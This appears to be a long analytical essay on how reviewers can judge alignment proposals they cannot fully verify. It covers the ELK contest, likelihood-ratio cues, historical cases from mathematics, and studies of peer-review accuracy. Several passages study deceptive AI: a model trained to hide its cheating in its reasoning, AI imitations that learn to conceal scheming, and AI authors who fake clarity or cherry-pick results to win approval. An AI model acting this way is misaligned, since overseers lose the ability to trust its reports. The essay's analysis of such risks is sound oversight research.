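One of the prize-winning strategies, from Sam Marks, is a good test of the four standards. The strategy is to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, then a quarter, until on the tenth it goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened. A human simulator answers that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts, then abruptly switches to answering that it is safe in the tenth.

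This proposal survived the existing counterexamples, so it was progress by the contest's standard. The organisers then found a new counterexample. Developers would measure how much the world has changed by comparing the predictor's internal states. But a predictor might describe the world in sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the description while greatly changing the world it describes. With such a predictor, the penalty could favour the human simulator.

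The standard is attractive mainly because researchers who agree on little else can often agree on whether a described situation defeats a proposal. But someone still has to judge whether a counterexample is new. For one group of entries, the organisers had a counterexample that was technically different from an old one but identical in structure, and they weren't sure whether those entries deserved a prize. Nobody knows how many counterexamples remain, either, so it is hard to tell how much progress it is to remove one.

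### Addressing the central difficulty

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judges proposals by whether they address what he considers a hard and neglected part of alignment. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he calls it the "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to many new domains but the good behaviour it learned in training does not.

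Soares thinks ELK mostly assumes this problem away. After the turn, a system may gain abilities by means other than training, as people gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to train the bad behaviour out. The system's concepts may also become unreadable to the reporter. Someone who scanned the brains of mammals as they evolved might learn to decode their vision well, but find the same tools useless once one species began to do abstract mathematics. Even if the reporter could still read the system's concepts, developers would have to keep the reporter honest too. Soares warns that he may be misrepresenting the people he criticises, and he approves of work on other real problems. But by this standard Marks's penalty makes no progress on the hard part, because it depends on a reporter that can read the predictor's concepts.

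Soares is kinder to Wentworth, who suspects that concepts have a common format, set by the world rather than by the mind that uses them. If so, people might find familiar concepts even inside an alien mind. Soares doubts this, but he welcomes the research because its success would help with the hard problem. So a proposal can meet his standard even if he expects it to fail.

The standard is useful when a field works only on its easier problems, but it depends on the evaluator being right about which problem is central. Soares imagines a critic who finds him overconfident about the sharp left turn and thinks a little cleverness in training might prevent it. If the critic is right, an evaluator who follows Soares will reject useful work.

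### Finding a formulation that holds

Wentworth's own standard comes from *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), which begins with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people optimise for it. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel. Wentworth wants "True Names", his term for mathematical formulations of concepts that keep working however hard anyone optimises for them.

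He illustrates this with a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers might ensure the leak has zero correlation with the internal signal, but a clever adversary could still learn something. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is its square. The correlation is zero because −1 and 1 cancel, yet anyone who picks up the leak knows whether the internal signal was 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one signal reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to know the internal signal exactly. If the mutual information were zero, no adversary could learn anything from the leak.

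A reader objected in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?* that nobody can confirm that the mutual information between two physical signals is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that small errors do no harm as long as they are small everywhere. Suppose a score v never differs from the true value u by more than ε. If option a has the highest score and option b the highest true value, then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

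An evaluator whose scores were never off by more than 5 points would therefore pick a proposal at most 10 points worse than the best, however many the author had tried out. The reply is correct, but the scores would have to be that accurate for every proposal an author might submit, including very strange ones. Another commenter pointed out that the designers also have to know about every kind of leak. Zero mutual information in the radio signal doesn't protect secrets if the device also leaks them by vibrating.

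Wentworth also has an answer to Meno. He says people can tell they have the right formulation of a concept when it has robust relationships with other concepts. For example, the best reason to trust the modern definition of force is that experiments keep confirming that force equals mass times acceleration.

Marks's proposal needs a formulation of "the world has changed only a little" that still works under pressure from training. Similarity between the predictor's internal states doesn't work, as the word "not" shows. The organisers tried other versions and had similar trouble, since a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. They had found no version in which the direct translator was reliably more continuous than the human simulator. By Wentworth's standard, the proposal identifies a concept that needs a True Name but doesn't supply one.

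### Failing in a useful way

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) writes that he wouldn't bet on any current alignment proposal but still thinks the field is making progress. He borrows the idea of productive mistakes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes "mostly in the right direction". The two men's conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also mentions Copernicus, whose system at first predicted planetary positions less accurately than Ptolemy's. Shimi disagrees with ELK's constraints and with every solution proposed so far, but he values the problem because it has pushed people to solve it or to say exactly why it can't be solved or misses the point.

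Shimi's examples are all ideas that turned out well, and he concedes that most odd ideas will be garbage. An evaluator also needs a way to tell a productive mistake from an ordinary one, because anyone can claim to have learned something from a failure. One fair test is whether the failure rules out a whole class of proposals or shows what the next one must supply. Marks's proposal passes this test because anyone who wants to revive it now knows that they need a measure of change that doesn't depend on how the predictor stores its information.

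So Marks's proposal is progress by the contest's standard and by Shimi's, but not by Soares's or Wentworth's. All four verdicts seem reasonable, and they matter to different people. A funder deciding whether Marks should keep working could rely on the contest's standard or Shimi's. The company deciding whether to use a method in the spring can't, because a proposal can meet both and still be unsound. Wentworth's standard is the hardest to meet, but it is the closest to what the company needs, since a formulation that holds under heavy optimisation should also hold for a stronger system.

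### Why agreement falls from numbers to concepts

How much evaluators agree about progress depends on which of Carlsmith's three kinds of work they are judging: a number, normal science or conceptual research. He attributes the good record of normal science to experiments, which test ideas against data, and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. He observes that fields seem weaker where these are missing. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and theoretical physicists struggle to settle disputes that lead to no testable prediction.

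Evaluators can easily agree that a number improved, but that number may not measure what matters. Carlsmith cites work by Baker and colleagues, who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but didn't remove it, so counting the bad intentions it expressed would have misled evaluators.

The Baker result is an example of normal science. People can argue about what it means, but they can also run another experiment. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are unusually well placed to do this because they can look inside their models and repeat tests at computer speed, which biologists can't do with animals.

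In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle much before evaluators have to decide. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on its depth. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He does count the ELK report. *Agent foundations*, an essay about the kind of theory Wentworth works on, describes its author's work as not really mathematics or science, and suggests this is one reason many people don't "get" it.

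The ELK contest can be seen as an attempt to make conceptual research more like mathematics by fixing the conditions in advance. It partly worked, though the judges still had to make fuzzy judgments. The entries converged more than the organisers expected, but the entrants had all read the same report, which suggested several of the approaches.

### Two readings of the disagreement

Researchers disagree about much of the existing conceptual work. Soares thinks ELK misses the hard problem, while Shimi thinks it has been productive. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that almost nobody is focusing on the technical challenges that seem most central to him. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is equally pessimistic about current research, but calls alignment a machine-learning problem on which people can do "real science". According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual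 alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant.

One reading is that the evaluators are weak. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, as saying that effective altruists, members of a movement that takes AI risk seriously, had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't tell which of two honest men is right, they have little hope of checking the work of an alien mind that might be lying. This is one participant's impression, but the dispute is real, and both sides have had plenty of time to explain themselves. Philosophers still disagree about most of their large questions after more than two thousand years, which also counts against the idea that time will bring agreement.

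The other reading is that the field is young, and Carlsmith calls the discussion "quite young and immature". Some of the disagreement is about how future AI systems will behave. Judging papers better can't settle that, but this disagreement should shrink as those systems arrive. Carlsmith notes that researchers can already test some ideas about deceptive models and AI-assisted oversight that used to be purely theoretical. Other disagreements are about standards. Shimi and Soares could agree on every fact about ELK, including that no proposal so far solves it, and still differ on whether the work was progress. Philosophy is also less discouraging than it looks, because philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers.

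Both readings seem partly right. If researchers disagree mainly because the field is young, they should come to agree on questions that experiments have tested, and the remaining disputes should be about questions not yet tested. If evaluators are weak, disputes should continue even after the evidence is in, with each side explaining away the results it dislikes. More research would help a young field but might not help weak evaluators. The company has to decide by the spring, and the field will not have matured by then.

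## Cues in the content of a proposal

The reviewers can't determine whether the theory in the eighty-page proposal is right, but they can look for cues. They can work out partly by arithmetic how much a cue should change their minds.

### How much a cue should move belief

A cue's likelihood ratio is the probability that a sound proposal has the cue divided by the probability that an unsound one does. Suppose a company receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 (5 per cent) are sound. One cue appears in 80 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Another appears in 60 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the unsound ones, so its ratio is 3. If the cues are independent, 24 sound proposals (50 × 0.8 × 0.6) and 38 unsound ones (950 × 0.2 × 0.2) have both. A proposal with both cues has about a 39 per cent chance of being sound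 (24 in 62).

The calculation is faster with odds, which start at 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 and then by 3 gives 12 to 19, again about 39 per cent. A missing cue lowers the odds. Only 20 per cent of the sound proposals lack the first cue, against 80 per cent of the unsound ones, so a proposal without it has odds of 1 to 76, or about 1.3 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ratios for alignment proposals, but the arithmetic shows how much evidence a confident approval needs. Raising the probability from 5 to 95 per cent takes a combined ratio of 361, and four independent cues with a ratio of 4 each give only 256. Real cues are also rarely independent. If every proposal with the first cue also had the second, perhaps because careful writers produce both, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 17 per cent.

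A capability gap can lower a cue's ratio because reviewers fail to recognise the cue in sound proposals, or because the author is able to put it into unsound ones. If 60 per cent of the unsound proposals had the first cue instead of 20 per cent, its ratio would fall from 4 to 1.3 with no change in the sound proposals.

### The difficulty and the idea, stated up front

Yudkowsky looks for a short statement of the key difficulty and of the idea that overcomes it. In an online discussion about handing alignment research to AI systems, he pointed out that people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, and asked how they could justifiably trust an AI system to supply good ones. He wanted a simple principle, not a large diagram with so many parts that nobody can spot the mistake. When a long paper doesn't explain the problem and the solution at the start, he suspects that its author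 is like the inventor of a perpetual-motion machine. The inventor doesn't believe that any single wheel breaks the conservation of energy, but has lost track of where the energy goes because the machine is too complicated.

The cue is informative because an author who has overcome a difficulty can usually say where they did it. A short statement is also easier to attack. The researcher Yudkowsky was questioning answered briefly that AI systems that imitate a top researcher working for three months would build and check imitations that could work for six, and so on. Another commenter soon raised a concern about one step, that if developers caught an early imitation scheming, training it not to scheme might only teach it to hide the signs. The researcher agreed that preventing such deception was the main problem left for people to solve.

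An unsound proposal can also open clearly, since false ideas are often simple. A more capable author can work out which difficulty the reviewers care about and write the opening they hope for. The author may also see a difficulty that the reviewers have never noticed, so that a sound proposal looks beside the point. The lack of a clear opening is probably more informative than its presence. An AI author can rewrite an opening in seconds, so an opening that leaves out the main idea suggests that the idea has no short version.

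### Results that rule a proposal out

A patent examiner can reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding the faulty part, because the machine would violate the conservation of energy. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, uses theorems in the same way. He wanted to decide in ten minutes or less whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading, without dismissing a genius or spending too much time on cranks' work.

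One of Aaronson's signs that a proof is wrong is that the approach conflicts with a known impossibility result, which the authors never mention. He once spent four months proving such a result and could then reject papers that violated it without reading them. Another sign is that the approach would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false. His example is a proof that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. If the same argument works for 2SAT, a simpler version that computers can solve quickly, it must be wrong. One commenter recalled a paper with this fault. Its author replied that a key lemma didn't hold for 2SAT because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That reply in effect assumes that 3SAT has no fast algorithm, which the paper was supposed to prove.

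The five reviewers can try this on the honesty proposal. Suppose its argument that the new training produces honest models relies only on people rating the models' answers as true. The same argument would apply to a model that tells people what they already believe, like the human simulator in the ELK report, so it proves too much. The reviewers could notice this without understanding the theory's central concept.

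If a proposal contradicts a well-established result, that is strong evidence against it, even when its author is much more capable than the evaluators. *Strong uncontainability*, a reference article about plans that people couldn't recognise as good in advance, gives the example that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. But the absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence for a proposal, because a capable author knows the same theorems and will avoid contradicting them, and alignment has few theorems. Reviewers can also misapply a theorem, for example when a sound proposal avoids an impossibility result by dropping one of the result's assumptions in a way the reviewers don't follow.

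Aaronson often finds a vaguer cue decisive: the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to a friend blindfolding you, driving you around Boston for twenty minutes, and then claiming that you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs, but you never crossed an ocean, so you are more likely to be in Chinatown.

Readers disagreed about how Aaronson's ten signs that a paper is wrong applied to a celebrated, correct proof that a computer can tell in polynomial time whether a number is prime. One informed commenter thought the paper showed three of the signs, including weak techniques and the lack of a new idea, but Aaronson had seen a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had tried it before. He warns that a correct paper can fail some of his tests and that a wrong one can pass all ten.

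### The parts that reviewers can check

If an author makes mistakes in the parts reviewers can check, there are probably more in the parts they can't. Finding no mistakes is less informative. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the reviewers check 20 of them at random. If five steps are wrong, the reviewers will miss all five 32 per cent of the time, so a clean check has a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of there being no errors rather than five. If only one step is wrong, which can be enough to ruin a proof or an alignment method, they will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and the ratio is 1.25.

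Reviewers usually check the parts they can, such as the code and the fall from 20 to 2 per cent, rather than a random sample. The author will have taken most care over those parts. As the capability gap grows, reviewers can check less, and any flaw is more likely to be in the parts they can't check. If it is certain to be there, a clean check is as likely for a flawed proposal as for a sound one (a likelihood ratio of 1). Reviewers can do better by picking steps at random and asking the author to expand each one until they can follow it.

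### Predictions that could have failed

According to Nguyen's *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher J. D. Trout holds that scientists know they have a good explanation when it makes good predictions. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a theory when it would have been unlikely to succeed if the theory were wrong. The fall in false statements is weak evidence, because many wrong theories would also predict that training against false statements reduces them. Suppose the theory also predicts that the method will fail on one type of question where nobody would otherwise expect trouble. If that failure has a 90 per cent chance of happening when the theory is right and a 10 per cent chance when it is wrong, observing it gives a likelihood ratio of 9 in the theory's favour.

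The ratio is that high only if the author made the prediction before seeing the result. If an author makes 20 independent predictions of this kind from a wrong theory, there is an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one comes true, and the author may report only that one. An AI author could run 20 small experiments in an afternoon. Reviewers would therefore want to choose the experiments themselves and have the predictions in writing before anyone runs them.

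A more capable author may also predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the stated theory. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years without knowing what caused them.

### A method that other experts can use

Other experts who get new results with a method have many chances to run into its errors. They also show that it doesn't depend on some choice the author forgot to mention. One commenter on Aaronson's post said the acid test of a paper is whether readers can see a way to use its methods in their own work. For example, another team might apply the honesty proposal's training to its own models and run its own tests.

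People can also learn and use false systems. Nguyen describes how conspiracy theories let followers quickly explain almost any event and fit new events into the same story. So successful use is evidence that a method is sound only if something other than the method decides what counts as success. A large capability gap may prevent other experts from learning even a sound method. It may also leave them dependent on the author's help whenever they get stuck, in which case their results are weaker evidence of whether the method works without the author.

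### The feeling of having understood

A reviewer who comes to follow the theory may feel that everything makes sense. Nguyen argues that people use this feeling to decide when to stop inquiring, since they have limited time and can rarely investigate anything fully. They take confusion as a sign to keep going and clarity as a sign that they have done enough.

According to Nguyen, a manipulator who wants to fake clarity would try to reproduce both the moment when scattered facts suddenly fit together and the lasting sense of being able to explain new cases with ease. The manipulator has an advantage over an honest author because the manipulator's theory doesn't have to be accurate, only satisfying enough that readers stop looking for flaws.

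Experiments support part of Nguyen's account, showing that people are more likely to accept a claim if it is familiar or if they read it in a more legible font. Nguyen also cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who found that ease of thinking is a good guide to truth when most of the claims a person encounters are true. That condition doesn't hold for reviewers who mostly read unsound proposals. Nguyen presents his broader account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

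The feeling of understanding a proposal probably has a likelihood ratio a little above 1, because real understanding produces it too. Bridge builders learn when to distrust the feeling because bad bridges fall down, but alignment reviewers get few such corrections. Reviewers can make the feeling a better cue by using the theory to predict the result of an experiment they haven't seen. If they get it wrong, either they have misunderstood the theory or it is false. A capability gap makes the feeling less reliable, because a very good explainer can make a false theory seem clear, and a true theory may never become clear to the reviewers.

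### Hardy reads Ramanujan's letter

In January 1913, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras with little university education. It contained pages of formulas and almost no proofs. According to the novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy's, two other Cambridge mathematicians had already sent Ramanujan's work back without comment.

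Hardy described his own reaction in a lecture in 1936. He already knew some of the formulas, or had proved similar ones. Others he thought he could prove, and he did, with a good deal more trouble than he expected. A few defeated him completely, including this one:

1 / (1 + e^(−2π) / (1 + e^(−4π) / (1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

Anyone with a calculator can check that both sides are about 0.998136. This is good evidence for a formula nobody present can prove, but it isn't conclusive, because two numbers can be very close without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth away from a whole number but isn't one.

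Hardy had reason to take Ramanujan's harder formulas seriously because the ones he could check were usually right, even on problems that Hardy found difficult. He reasoned that the formulas he could not verify must be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He added that great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill. This is an argument about a likelihood ratio, and it works only if a convincing fake is harder to produce than genuine work. Hardy could fairly assume this about a clerk in 1913, but it may not hold for an AI system, especially if its training rewarded it for convincing people.

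Hardy was right about those formulas, but the letter also contained a serious mistake. Ramanujan claimed to have a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with an error that stays small however large the number gets. The formula closely fits the counts mathematicians had at the time, but its error grows without limit. An evaluator who trusted the whole letter because the checkable parts were so good would have accepted this claim too, but Hardy wrote back asking for proofs.

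### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician in Kyoto, is a harder case. In 2012 he posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, it is 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 = 330, but for 5 + 27 = 32, it is only 30. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

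Mochizuki's proof depends on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he developed alone over some twenty years. Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern* describes pages of cryptic definitions followed by very short proofs stating that the result follows from them. Many mathematicians trusted his reputation and thought they only needed to catch up with him, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). But workshops in 2015 and 2016 failed to spread understanding of the theory.

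In 2018, Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that year, and Jakob Stix travelled to Japan to discuss Mochizuki's proof with him. They objected to one step, Corollary 3.12. Roughly, the theory links two copies of the same number system by raising numbers to a power N. The link preserves multiplication, because (a × b)ᴺ = aᴺ × bᴺ, but not addition. For example, (1 + 2)² is 9, while 1² + 2² is 5. Mochizuki claims that one can still compare the two copies with only a small error.

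According to Mochizuki's summary of the result in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), a quantity called the height equals N times itself, up to a small discrepancy. The height therefore can't be very large. For instance, if h and 10h differ by at most 90, then 9h ≤ 90, so h is at most 10. The proof needs a limit of this kind on the height.

Scholze and Stix think the two copies differ only in their labels. Put simply, they argue that treating the copies as the same and tracking the factor N throughout forces the error to be as large as the difference it was meant to limit. In the example, 9h ≤ 90 becomes 9h ≤ 9h, which is true for every h and so doesn't limit it. They consider the gap serious and impossible to close. Mochizuki replies that they have equated distinct objects and that the gap comes from their own simplification.

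The proof appeared in 2021 in a journal whose editor-in-chief was Mochizuki, though the other editors said he took no part in the decision. Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, where he finds a gap in Mochizuki's argument but also says that his own theory includes Mochizuki's as a special case.

Most of the field still regards the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. In April 2026, Mochizuki reported that his group had started translating the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The group was early in the first of five stages, and the code wasn't ready for release.

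The cues mostly count against Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Inference (2019), a review of science, contrasts it with two other cases. Number theorists could see that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem was groundbreaking, although it turned out to have a flaw, and that Grigori Perelman's ideas about the Poincaré conjecture were new before anyone had finished checking them. Few people outside Mochizuki's circle have recognised such ideas in IUT, the theory behind his proof. The Wiles example also shows that a recognisable new idea is better evidence that work is valuable than that it is correct.

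Mochizuki says that other mathematicians won't study his theory in detail until they see a transparent summary, but that they can't properly understand its logic until they have studied it in detail. Most of the work is uncontroversial, and he points out that the earlier results and the numerical part have never been in dispute. But the disagreement is about one step, and checking the others wouldn't settle it.

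A proof's failure to spread is weaker evidence against it when its author is far more capable than the other experts. Suppose 90 per cent of unsound proofs still haven't convinced the field after more than a decade, but only 5 per cent of sound ones haven't. The failure then divides the odds of soundness by 18. If the proof is beyond the other experts, perhaps half of the sound proofs like it would fail to spread, and the odds would fall by less than half. The failure is strong evidence against Mochizuki's proof because Scholze and other leading number theorists are unlikely to be that far behind him. People judging a much more capable AI system couldn't assume the gap was that small, so their failure to follow its argument would be only weak evidence against it.

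Ramanujan was easier to judge partly because he sent many separate results of varying difficulty, whereas Mochizuki offered one long chain of reasoning. The company could ask an AI author for a range of results like Ramanujan's. If the theory of honesty is as powerful as the proposal claims, it should also produce smaller results, including some that the reviewers can prove or test themselves.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

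Hardy could understand what Ramanujan's formulas claimed, even when he couldn't prove them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines judges who know much less. People in the eleventh century want to cool a house and see a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation. They might see why bringing in cold water from a river would help, but they wouldn't recognise the sketch as a good solution because they don't know the facts that make an air conditioner work.

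An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and releases the heat outdoors. It then lets the gas expand, which makes the gas cold enough to cool the room. Someone who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature would see only a pump and some pipes in the design. *Strong uncontainability* gives a version of this example in which a person from the tenth century imagines the exact blueprint and still doesn't expect it to work.

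Yudkowsky uses the example again in *AGI Ruin*, with people from the thirteenth century. He argues that people can't tell by inspection whether a much more capable AI system's plans will have good consequences, because they will rely on facts about the world that people don't know.

The thought experiment is less discouraging if the author can explain the design. Someone could teach the eleventh-century judges about pressure by letting them feel a pump grow hot, then build up to the full machine. Alignment proposals also come with explanations, and many of the facts behind them may be just as easy to demonstrate on a small scale. But such demonstrations help people who lack knowledge more than people who lack ability. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people could understand a superintelligence's methods even after seeing them, or would be like a chimpanzee in front of an air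 conditioner. The judges could also settle the matter by switching the machine on, but nobody can safely test a powerful AI system that way.

Without a test or an explanation they can follow, the judges can't tell from the design itself whether it would work. Suppose they see two sketches, one complete and the other missing the narrow valve through which the gas expands. Both have pipes that fit together neatly, and neither breaks a law of nature the judges know or contains an idea they recognise. Each of these cues is as likely in the useless design as in the working one, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. A judge who gave the working design a 5 per cent chance before seeing it should still give it 5 per cent afterwards.

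## How accurately experts judge research before the results are in

Researchers can test an evaluator's overall judgement without knowing which cues the evaluator weighed to reach it. They have done this for conference papers, ideas for AI experiments and findings in psychology. Some of these studies measure agreement (how often judges reach the same verdict), and others measure accuracy (how often the verdict turns out to be right).

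### Two committees and the same papers

The 77 per cent agreement that impressed Leike comes from an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran it as the conference's programme chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). They picked a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each paper to two committees that didn't know about each other. The committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent expected by chance.

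The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Both rejected 462 papers, authors withdrew another 118 after seeing the reviews, and both committees accepted only 99. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6 per cent of the time. Acceptance was still informative, because a paper that one committee had rejected had only a 15 per cent chance of being accepted by the other.

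Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found much the same in their earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2014. The two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers (26 per cent), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at another large conference, ICLR, by simulating a second committee. With three reviewers per paper, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matches what NeurIPS found that year.

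The committees' choices were more arbitrary when the standard was higher. The 2021 NeurIPS committees selected 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. They disagreed 8 per cent less than they would have by chance, compared with 35 per cent less for ordinary acceptances. These selections also depended on how widely a paper would appeal, so they don't measure quality alone. But Leike's case for a strict panel depends on the panel keeping the sound proposals when it accepts fewer, and the NeurIPS committees rarely agreed on which papers were best.

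Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement. In 45 per cent, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7 per cent did the reviewer think the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Such disputes matter most for an alignment proposal, because a company with only one committee wouldn't know that it had missed a problem.

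### Consistent and wrong

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would always agree if they chose papers by how many references each one listed, but their decisions would be worthless. To find out whether the 2014 reviewers had chosen well, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited each paper in the following seven years.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), perhaps partly because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Even so, one rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the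 accepted ones.

Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of citations for accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. Nguyen warns that clarity can also make people stop looking for flaws. Citations are also a poor measure of soundness, since people cite papers for being famous, useful or wrong.

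### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Whether an experiment works is a better test of judgement than a citation count. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) began with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and safety. Researchers had written some, and an AI system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea had scored the AI system's ideas higher.

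The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. Each chose a topic and received an idea on it at random, without learning who or what had written it. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and wrote short papers about them. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing the source. These are the average scores out of 10 for the 19 ideas from people and the 24 from the AI system:

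| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost 2 points overall, and the people's ideas lost 0.6. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. The people's ideas ended up ahead, but there were so few projects that the lead could be due to chance.

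Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed that the methods would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Others gave credit for experiments that were never run. One AI idea proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer called this evaluation a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer objected to the AI judge. Researchers replaced human studies this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas didn't change the result. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

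The study found no sign that experts could tell which untested ideas would succeed, even though people's ideas kept almost the same average scores after the experiments on three of the four measures. The correlation between an idea's predicted effectiveness and its score after the experiments was 0.02 for people's ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For the overall score, it was 0.16 and −0.09. With about 20 ideas in each group, these figures are too imprecise to rule out a modest relation, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real relation look weaker.

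### Guessing which of two methods will win

Scores out of 10 may be an unfair test of experts, because reviewers use the scale differently. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a simpler task. They took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

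Twenty-five experts judged 45 difficult pairs of research ideas on five topics, including alignment. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it, and the majority was right 48.9 per cent of the time. The most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, was right 60 per cent of the time on average. The experts also tended to favour mathematically complex methods that didn't work.

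Each expert agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement at NeurIPS. This is only a little more than chance would produce. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts' majority verdicts were also no more likely to be correct than coin tosses.

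A language model trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to search the literature did better, getting 64.4 per cent of the same 45 pairs right. The sample is small, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, but the model also scored 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, with ideas from both people and an AI system, it scored 63.6 per cent. Models without this training did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat leading ones.

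So the descriptions contained information about which method would win, and the experts failed to use it. The models learned to use it from thousands of examples with known answers. Alignment researchers could collect such examples for benchmark scores, but they have none that show whether a method kept a dangerous system honest.

### Judges who could not have done the work

People can sometimes judge research they couldn't have done. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a psychology PhD to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate, meaning a new team would get the same result. Their predictions were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

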